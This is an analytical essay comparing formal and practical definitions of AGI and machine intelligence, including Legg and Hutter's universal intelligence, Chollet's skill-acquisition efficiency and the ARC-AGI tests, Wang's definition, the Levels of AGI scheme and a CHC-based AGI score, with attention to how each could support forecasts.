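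An AIXI that uses this machine will do nothing, because it believes that any action would probably end all its future reward. Since it never acts, it never finds out that it is wrong. It would risk an action only if it expected almost no reward from continuing to do nothing. The same method can make AIXI predict only a third of the digits in a sequence of zeros and ones correctly, when tossing a coin would get half right.

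Such an AIXI can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score on the ordinary measure. One can instead keep AIXI the same and change the machine that defines the measure, so that "do nothing" gets nearly the highest score. One can also give nearly all the weight to a world where AIXI's first move leads to zero reward forever and any other first move leads to full reward. AIXI then scores almost 0, while agents that make a different first move score almost 1. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

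Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but excluding such machines on the grounds that nobody would choose them requires a definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to find one by looking at how easily machines can simulate one another, and found that his method has no solution. Another idea is to allow only machines that have a short translation program to and from some standard machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that this just moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

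Legg and Veness reply instead that they expect a very powerful agent to score well whichever machine is used, provided it can practise on sample environments before the test. Leike and Hutter's results make this doubtful for some agents, since an agent that avoids trying things may learn little from practice. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still gives the same construction as a reason why AIXI doesn't always end up acting optimally.

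The formula needs weights, so its dependence on them is hard to remove. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no method does better than any other when averaged equally over all problems. Critics have argued from these theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that the theorems do not apply, because their formula does not treat all environments equally. But this also means that one agent can be more intelligent than another only relative to some choice of which environments matter most.

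### Computation, reward and simple worlds

Even with an agreed reference machine, nobody could calculate Υ exactly. Confirming that a program is the shortest for an environment requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of these run forever, and no general method can identify which.

Legg and Hutter accept this and compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularity, although no test can check for every possible regularity. If they defined it as whatever passes today's tests, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed. Legg and Hutter would rather keep an ideal definition and improve the tests. This is a good defence of the formula as a definition, but forecasters need something measurable.

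Other researchers have changed the formula to make it computable. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests giving more weight to environments that a computer can simulate quickly, instead of those with short programs. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. But someone then has to choose the tasks and weights, and Legg and Hutter had criticised other intelligence tests for leaving that choice open.

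The formula also ignores how much computation an agent uses. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent in conversation but only looks up its replies in an impossibly large table. An agent with such a table for every environment would score as highly as one that reasons. Legg and Hutter write that they "simply do not care" about this, as long as the agent succeeds. They argue that if a rat had human abilities, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

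That is convincing for the meaning of the word "intelligence", but cost matters in many forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI limits its cost to five times that of human labour, whereas an agent could have a very high Υ even if it needed more computers than exist. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* therefore adds energy use to the comparison. The original formula does reward one kind of efficiency, since an agent that learns from little experience starts collecting rewards sooner.

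Reducing every goal to reward is also an oversimplification, as Legg and Hutter partly concede. In people, signals such as pain come from inside the body, not from the outside world. But an agent that controlled its own rewards could give itself the maximum, which Legg and Hutter compare to taking drugs. They think a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between the agent and the environment, but they left it out to keep the formula simple.

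*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to goals other than collecting reward and proves that a best strategy still exists. This generalizes the agent, but a measure of intelligence would also have to specify which goals count and how much weight each gets. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that the formula already assumes that success in very different environments can be measured on one scale. Someone who believes that musical and mathematical ability are separate intelligences would reject that assumption.

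Finally, simple environments dominate the sum. In the worked example, environment A has 62% of the total weight on the first machine. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, chess would have a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, and most human occupations would presumably have even less. Complex environments matter more as a group than individually, because long programs far outnumber short ones, but most of these environments are nothing like the world people live in.

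Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects this justification. The number series example shows that people who set tests prefer simple rules, but it does not show that simple environments matter most.

### Tests based on the formula

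In 1998, before the formula existed, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test, a practical test in which people or machines continue series of letters. The series "a, d, g, j" is easy, with a complexity of 9. The series "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12 because it alternates between one series that runs backwards from a (a, z, y, x) and another that skips every second letter (a, c, e). The next letter is therefore g.

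To make complexity computable, the C-test uses a measure called Kt, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. The test also excludes ambiguous questions. For example, the series "a, b, b, c, c" could continue with c, if each letter appears once more often than the one before, or with d, if every letter after a appears twice. Legg and Hutter's main criticism is that the test-taker only watches a series and never acts on anything.

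In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test for any kind of agent. They called it an "anytime" test because the examiner can stop it at any moment, though the estimate of the agent's intelligence improves the longer the test runs. Legg and Veness describe related experiments by a team that included Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, in which people and a program moved between three, six or nine states while the rewarding and punishing states changed in a fixed pattern. The people did no better than the program, which used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each state.

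Legg and Veness suspect that the patterns, being simple but random, suited algorithms more than people. That seems likely, but many of the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula are also short, abstract programs that don't resemble everyday life, so people might do badly in those too.

Legg and Veness built a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), which generates environments from random programs in a language with eight basic symbols. Each extra bit makes a particular program half as likely, so simple environments appear more often without the need to calculate K. The test runs every program twice, once with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random scores zero.

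They tested six kinds of agent, most of them on 10,000 programs. After 100,000 rounds in each environment, the agents ranked in the order the researchers had expected. From lowest to highest, they were a random agent, one that only tracked each action's average reward, three versions of Q-learning, and an approximation of AIXI that a computer can run. The AIXI approximation did not come first in shorter trials, apparently because its detailed model of the environment takes longer to learn. Its score also rose consistently as it did more planning.

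Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had 20 or more, and many with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. The results barely changed when they altered details of the language, such as the number of values a memory cell can hold. They take this as encouraging but call it only one data point. It barely tests Leike and Hutter's later objection, because all the variants were versions of one simple language. A language with short programs for three-dimensional space or elementary physics would have been a better test.

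Legg and Veness also thought a reference machine that resembled the real world would give more relevant results but be much harder to build. Fifteen years later, *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) used a language model as the reference machine for a new C-test. The model was trained on human writing, so descriptions that people find natural take few bits to encode. One series begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and the short description "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy" is enough to continue it. On a minimal computer, a program would have to list every country.

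Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. They did much worse on questions with a higher calculated complexity, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between complexity and performance. Their scores also largely agreed (a correlation of 0.76) with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The test can generate and check questions that no current model can answer. For the strongest model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5, these questions covered a range of about 190 bits, and each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the answer.

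This choice of machine is easier to defend than an arbitrary one, but a model trained on different writing would give different complexities. The new test also measures less than Legg and Hutter's formula does. The task is still to continue a series, so an agent that could not plan or explore might do well.

### A scale without a threshold

A forecaster needs an event that can happen by a certain date, but the formula provides only a scale. It doesn't define any value of Υ as human-level or as AGI. A forecast such as "Υ above 0.6 by 2035" would be precise, but nobody could calculate the score, and 0.6 could mean something different on every reference machine.

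One could add a threshold by choosing a practical test and using the typical human score. But in the experiments Legg and Veness describe, Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, had already matched people by 2011. By that standard, human-level AI arrived decades ago. Most people would reject this conclusion and would probably look for another test on which humans still do better. Their idea of AGI would then determine the test, and the formula would contribute little.

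Legg and Hutter do not use the formula to forecast either. Both co-wrote a paper on what may follow AGI, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). *From AGI to ASI* describes machine intelligence as a continuum that ends with a theoretical ideal, Universal AI, but it defines the stages along the way informally. For example, it describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans, which is a higher standard than the "best human brains" in Bostrom's 1998 definition.

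Genewein and colleagues estimate the pace of progress by extrapolating computing power. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher investment and 3 times from better algorithms, and round the result down to tenfold growth a year. Predicting how that growth will translate into abilities is harder, and they recommend combining results from existing benchmarks to do it.

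According to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*, Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 in a 2011 blog post and repeated the forecast to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. In a later interview, reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he made the same forecast for "minimal AGI", which he defines as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most humans typically perform. Full AGI would cover the entire range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies. He expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

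Both of Legg's definitions compare machines with people, which he and Hutter had avoided in their formula. Minimal AGI is a fairly low standard, since most people, like Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", lack the skills of specialists. His 2028 forecast is therefore for an easier event than the one AI Impacts asked about, which researchers gave a 50% chance of happening by 2042. He also co-wrote "Levels of AGI", a scheme that grades machines against skilled adults.

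## Intelligence as efficient learning in Chollet and Wang

Under Legg and Hutter's formula, an agent that looks up every answer in a table is as intelligent as one that works out the same answers. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought this difference was crucial. He argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task shows little about a machine's intelligence unless we also know how much knowledge the machine started with and how much practice it had.

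### How developers buy skill

A developer can give a machine skill by building in prior knowledge. If an engineer solves an IQ-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program will solve the puzzle, but only the engineer has shown intelligence.

A developer can also make a program more skilled by giving it more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it copies the response stored with the most similar one. With unlimited data, this program could master any video game, but nothing it learned would help it play a different one.

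OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, came fairly close to this. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. In 1973 the psychologist Allen Newell listed planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning among the abilities that chess involves. Deep Blue became the best player in the world without most of them, and Chollet thinks its success taught researchers little about human thought.

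### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skill "over a scope of tasks, with respect to priors, experience, and generalization difficulty". The scope is the set of tasks considered. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts learning a task, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the situations in the final test differ from those the system met while practising.

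Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program. Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough, and H(S) its length in bits. H(S | X) is the length of the shortest program that produces S when it can consult X for free, so it is small if X already contains most of S. This gives three fractions:

- **Priors:** P = [H(S) − H(S | system at the start)] / H(S). This is the share of the solution that the system already contains. Knowledge that has nothing to do with the task hardly counts.
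- **Experience:** E = Σ [H(S | system) − H(S | system, new data)] / H(S), summed over every step of training. Each step counts for as much as a perfect learner in the system's position could have got from it.
- **Generalisation difficulty:** GD = H(S | system at the start, B) / H(S), where B is the shortest program that does perfectly in practice.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true". The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the test point, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. If the shortest rule that fit the training examples always worked in the test, generalisation difficulty would be zero, and so would the task's contribution to intelligence.

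The full formula is:

Intelligence = average over all tasks in the scope of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as good enough, and ω is the value people place on reaching it. C is a curriculum, meaning one possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the curricula that bring the system up to θ, so a system that learns the task half the time gets roughly half the credit.

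Suppose the shortest program that plays a new card game well is 1,000 bits long. Three systems all reach the same skill every time, and ω × θ is 1. Two of them start with 200 bits of relevant knowledge. One of these learns fast and needs 300 bits of relevant information from practice, while the other needs 1,300 bits because it has to see the same things repeatedly. The third system's developers built in 900 bits, so it has little left to learn.

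| System | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Mostly built in | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The three systems would tie in a tournament, but by Chollet's measure the fast learner is three times as intelligent as the slow one. The third system's priors lower its score by making the denominator larger and also by reducing GD, because a system that already contains most of the solution has little need to generalise.

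Nobody can calculate these numbers, or Legg and Hutter's score, for a real system. Under Chollet's formula, the same system is also more intelligent if it has a better teacher, an odd consequence that Chollet accepts. But his formula depends less on the choice of reference machine than Legg and Hutter's does. When the solution is 1,000 bits long, a change of ten bits moves P by only about one percentage point.

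*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, makes a broader objection. One speaker doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but grants that efficient learning is a sign of it. Chollet would probably not mind, since he wanted a definition that would guide research and did not claim to have found the one true definition.

### Why people set the scale

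Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's aim of a single scale for all possible minds. He compares human intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, which is far more than evolution prepared anyone for, but would die on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules, always going to the farthest remaining point.

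Chollet argues that researchers must choose a scope before measuring intelligence, and that human tasks are the only scope they can now assess sensibly. For a fair comparison, he says, two systems must be able to learn the same tasks and must reach the same level of skill, and they should start with similar priors. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience.

### The ARC tests

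Chollet published his formula with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each of its 1,000 tasks shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. In one task, a red shape moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker must work out the rule and draw the result for a new grid, with every cell correct.

ARC's design controls for the terms in the formula without calculating them. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, the ideas about objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry that people seem to have from birth. Each task gives only a few examples, which limits experience, and 200 of the tasks were private, so developers could not prepare for them. Chollet admitted that he had no measure of each task's generalisation difficulty. He also warned that 1,000 tasks might overlap enough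 to allow shortcuts, and that nobody had shown whether ARC scores predict anything else.

Scores stayed below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In that year's competition, systems that kept training during the test reached 53.5%. Reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer, then made rapid progress.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, suggests that part of this progress may come from training on puzzles similar to those in the tests. A developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones, until few private tasks are new to it. The Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 referred to the colours by the numbers ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor that code. This shows that the model had seen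 ARC material, though it might have succeeded without it. *PotARCin* (2026) questions whether a model that produces the right grid in ARC-AGI-1 has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Task | Find the rule behind a few grids | The same, with several steps or interacting rules | Find the rules and the goal of a game by playing it |
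| Usual time for a person | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | About 8 minutes |
| Score | Share of tasks exactly right | Share of tasks exactly right | Number of actions compared with people |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

ARC-AGI-2 made the puzzles harder but kept the format. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to the improved test Chollet suggested in 2019, which would let the test-taker interact with a task and count how much feedback it needed. The 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 run on a grid of 64 by 64 cells and come without instructions. Only 25 are public, and these are deliberately easier than the rest and use different mechanics.

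The score compares the number of moves a machine takes to finish a level with the number people typically take. If people take 10 and the machine takes 20, it gets (10/20)², or 25%, for that level. Squaring the ratio further lowers the scores of machines that try everything until something works. Later levels count for more. Only moves that affect the game are counted, so thinking does not lower the score.

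Ten members of the public tried each game, and the Foundation kept the game if at least two of them finished every level. Its report that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that a typical person solves them all. The baseline for each level also comes only from people who completed that level.

### From 0.50% to 62.7% in six months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a top score of 0.37%, for a Gemini model. The baseline was then the second-best of the ten players. The Foundation's April revision uses a middling player instead, which is an easier standard, and under it the best model at release was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.50%.

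The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the record then rose to 7.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* put Astra at 62.7%. As of early October, nobody seems to have published a higher score under the same conditions.

Those conditions come from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. It gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and between moves a model keeps only the notes it has written. Astra scored 99.9% with a second version, the Provider Adapter, which uses each company's own tools for managing context. For Astra, those tools preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense long histories.

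The harness affected Astra's score more than the model's reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness.

Whether the higher score is fair depends on what the harness adds. Researchers at Duke University built one using a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. In Chollet's terms, the researchers had supplied priors for some games but not others.

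Astra's settings differ because they contain no advice about the games. OpenAI had already defended them in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), arguing that agents do best when they remember what they have done. Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. The Provider Adapter also seems closer to the human test, because people do not forget their reasoning after every move. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness.

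### Whether a perfect score would satisfy Chollet's definition

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it warned when it launched the benchmark that a top score would not be proof of AGI. The real world is more complex and open-ended than the benchmark's games, which have fixed rules and a definite end.

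That is a strong objection about scope. "Any skill a human can" includes nursing, negotiating and writing a novel, while ARC-AGI-3 covers one kind of puzzle game. Astra has at most matched people at that kind of game.

Even there, the score covers only part of Chollet's formula. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, but the number of actions reflects only the experience a system gathers during the game. What a model learned beforehand belongs to its priors, which nobody has measured. If Astra's training included thousands of similar games, P would be high and GD low, and the formula could give it a modest intelligence despite a perfect score.

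There is some evidence of this for Claude Opus 5, whose developers knew the format of ARC-AGI-3 while building the model. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved far less over its predecessor than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Guanghan Ning, who made Witness, thinks the pattern is consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, but his test can't show what Anthropic did. No comparable result for Astra is public.

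Chollet's 2019 rules would have prohibited the comparison with people. He wrote that such a test should not be used on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, and models trained on much of the internet know far more than the core knowledge it assumes. The formula is less strict than the rule because it does not count irrelevant knowledge, so knowledge of French history, for example, would not count against Astra in a game about moving coloured blocks.

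So a perfect score does not meet Chollet's definition, though it is good evidence of an ability he cares about, since Astra worked out private games without instructions in fewer moves than most people needed. The Standard run cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each, while human participants received roughly $13 per game before bonuses. Chollet's formula leaves out computing costs, although he suggested that others might add them.

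*ARC-AGI-3* describes the gap between AI and human-level intelligence as a moving target that requires new versions of the test, which further complicates forecasting. Someone can forecast when AI will reach a given score on a given version, but ARC Prize's AGI would arrive only when nobody could design another test that is easy for people and hard for machines.

### Wang's definition

Pei Wang, an AI researcher at Temple University, also treats learning as central to intelligence, but does not measure intelligence by success at tasks. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". For example, a doctor in a busy emergency department does not know everything about the patient and has no time to consider every possible illness, but she must still act and learn from the result.

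Wang distinguishes two kinds of definition. A dictionary definition describes how people use a word, and for AI that is simply whatever AI researchers do. A working definition sets a goal for research. He borrows four criteria for a good one from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had used them to define probability:

- **Similarity:** it should stay close to ordinary usage. A definition of intelligence has to include normal people and exclude a program that sorts lists, and it must not rule out animals or machines in advance.
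- **Exactness:** it should draw a clear boundary, without relying on words as vague as "mind" or "thinking".
- **Fruitfulness:** it should tell researchers what to build and what they can ignore.
- **Simplicity:** it should be easy to use.

The criteria can conflict, and Wang accepts that researchers will weigh them differently. His definition does well on similarity and simplicity. The sorting program does not count as intelligent under it, because the program already has all the knowledge and time its job requires. AIXI, the agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, presumably does not count either, since it has unlimited computing power. The definition is weaker on exactness. Wang thinks intelligence is a matter of degree, but his short definition gives no scale, and a mouse satisfies it. Chollet's formula is more exact, at least in theory, and ARC shows that it has been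 fruitful, but it is not simple.

### The replies to Wang

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several replies to Wang in 2020. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Rapaport (2020) objected that Wang had promised a definition of AI but defined only "intelligence", and that even this definition was just a theory of what intelligence is. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020) found Wang's case well argued but wanted a broader definition. He noted that Wang's definition goes with a particular research project, a reasoning system called NARS.

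Wang had already answered both points in his article. He had said that he was concerned with the concept of intelligence, not the word "artificial", so Rapaport's first point is correct but does little to weaken Wang's definition. He had also argued against breadth, on the grounds that a definition covering everything researchers do would leave a single project with no direction. This is a good reason for a research team to adopt a narrow definition, but not for other researchers, or a government writing an AI law, to adopt the same one.

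*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a smaller change that matters more for measurement. It accepts much of Wang's definition but suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role, as people do when they call an animal or a human expert intelligent. Otherwise, a system that constantly adapts but never becomes good at anything could count as intelligent. Chollet's formula avoids this problem because a system gets no credit for a task until it reaches the required skill. Wang could reply that a beginner who is learning fast is already intelligent, and that waiting for results confuses intelligence with what it produces. Chollet also treats skill as a product of intelligence, but he still needs results to measure anything.

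### What a survey about jobs would miss

Suppose a robot could learn to use any unfamiliar tool in three attempts, about as well as an apprentice in the first week. Chollet and Wang would both consider this a large advance. It would not count in the AI Impacts surveys, because their questions are about when machines will do tasks better and more cheaply than human workers, and the robot does nothing better than a trained worker. A method that let a model reach its present skill with a thousandth of the training data would not count either, unless it also made the model cheaper than people.

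Conversely, AI could automate all labor without being very intelligent in Chollet's or Wang's sense. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, today's reasoning models can automate work wherever they have enough knowledge of the field and developers can check their answers exactly. Companies could therefore take one occupation after another, collect the data, build the checks and train a system for each. If they did this for every occupation, they would achieve full automation of labor as AI Impacts defines it. Chollet would say that the skill came from the data and training the companies supplied, and that most of the intelligence was in their engineers. Wang would also be unimpressed by any system that had all the knowledge its job required and never needed to adapt.

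Companies probably couldn't automate every occupation on the list this way. Some occupations consist largely of dealing with problems nobody has seen before, and a scientist's work can't be collected as training data before anyone has done it. If those jobs are the last to be automated, the date in the surveys may depend on efficient learning after all.

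## Levels of AGI and scores built on human psychology

Most definitions of AGI set a single threshold, so they don't distinguish a system that narrowly misses it from one that falls far short. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, proposed a series of levels instead. In 2025, a group led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, proposed a score from 0 to 100%.

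### Six principles

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and drew six principles from them.

"Levels of AGI" proposes defining AGI by what a system can do, regardless of the processes inside it. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, so nobody could check a definition that required it. Gubrud's 1997 definition compared AI with the human brain in complexity and speed, but language models have succeeded without learning the way people do, which suggests that AGI need not resemble a brain.

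Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the best language models of 2023 were already AGIs because they could attempt so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues answer that a system must perform well as well as be general, and that a model that can write code or do mathematics but often gets it wrong does not yet perform well enough.

"Levels of AGI" says the tasks that define AGI should be cognitive, partly because robots lag behind software. It treats physical skill as making a system more general, but doesn't require it for AGI. It allows that a machine might need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks, but the body would be a means of reaching AGI, not part of its definition. It does require metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help, because developers can't prepare a system for every use in advance.

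Morris and colleagues would also judge a system by what it could do rather than by whether it is deployed, because laws or safety concerns might keep employers from using a capable one. Like AI Impacts, they would ask only whether machines could replace workers.

"Levels of AGI" also proposes that tests use tasks people value in real life, including artistic and social ones, even when a computer can't easily score the answers. Finally, it proposes that definitions mark stages on the way to AGI. Engineers had already defined such stages for self-driving cars, and regulators could then discuss the risks of each stage separately.

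### The levels and the systems of 2023

The scheme rates a system's performance against people and separates narrow systems from general ones, which handle a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
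| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None (this would be superintelligence) |

From Level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question. A system's written English, for example, is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This avoids a problem with Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", which is no use as a standard for specialised work.

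Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors, as of September 2023, as Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics. They therefore listed language models twice, as Competent narrow AI for a few tasks and as Level 1, "Emerging AGI", overall. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) wrongly says that they ranked the systems of the time as Competent narrow AI "rather than any level of genuine AGI".

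"Levels of AGI" also assigns levels to other people's definitions. It puts Legg's early description of AGI, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, at Level 2 and the OpenAI charter's definition at Level 4. If these placements are right, a person who forecasts "AGI" by Legg's definition and one who uses the charter's are predicting events two levels apart. But Level 4 is a strict reading of the charter, because OpenAI never specified which humans its systems must outperform.

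Nobody can yet use the levels to settle a forecast, because Morris and colleagues left open which tasks a general system must handle, how many, and whether any are compulsory. They rate a system by its minimum performance over "most" tasks, but later suggest the share should be very high, though probably below 100%. A system that matched the median skilled adult at 70% of tasks would reach Level 2 under the first wording but probably not under the second.

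The principles in "Levels of AGI" can conflict. The paper rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but said it might be only Competent in practice, since most users could not write prompts that brought out its best work. The principle of judging a system's potential supports the Expert rating, while the principle that tests should resemble real use supports Competent.

Autonomy has a separate scale, from a tool that a person fully controls to an agent that works alone. A company could build a Level 4 system and use it only as an adviser. The charter combines capability and autonomy by requiring "highly autonomous systems".

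### A score from ten domains

*A Definition of AGI* supplies a list of tasks, which the levels lack. Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They use a different name, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Replacement AI is close to what AI Impacts calls HLMI.

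They took their list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many tests and using factor analysis to find scores that rise and fall together. People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, and the theory represents this shared element as a general factor, *g*. Some tests are more closely related to each other than to the rest, and each such group points to a broad ability, such as reasoning or visual processing. The theory divides these broad abilities into more than 80 narrow ones.

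The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI paper, had listed 16 broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that they considered physical or sensory and built ten domains from the others. Each domain is worth ten points, which they divide among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, GPT-5 got 7 out of 10: 2 out of 2 for deduction, 2 out of 4 for induction, 2 out of 2 for understanding what other people know, 1 out of 1 for planning, and 0 out of 1 for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. The AGI score is the sum of all ten domain scores, and 100% counts as AGI.

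| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the aims of the Congress of Vienna | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Decide whether two tunes are the same | 2 | 4 |
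| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a film seen last weekend | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

A third of the 30-point gain came from vision and hearing, in which GPT-4 had scored zero. Both models scored zero for storing new memories. Developers stop training a model before release, and what a user tells it in one conversation does not change it for the next. Companies work around this by giving the model long documents or a record of earlier work to read each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think this one is too expensive and unreliable for tasks that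 require weeks of accumulated experience.

In August 2026, the project's website still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably do better at on-the-spot reasoning, which includes puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, since scores on those puzzles have risen sharply. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the paper describes tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, but two graders may give different scores.

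Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable. McGrew's list has one ability for storing and retrieving long-term memories, while theirs has two domains, so long-term memory gets double weight. Merging the two and weighting the resulting nine domains equally would give GPT-5 a score of 61%.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

A system with full marks in nine domains and none in memory storage would get an AGI score of 90%, though it might write an excellent legal brief one day and have no memory of the client the next. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores with it. They also compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its weakest component, but because the AGI score is an average, a missing component lowers it by only ten points.

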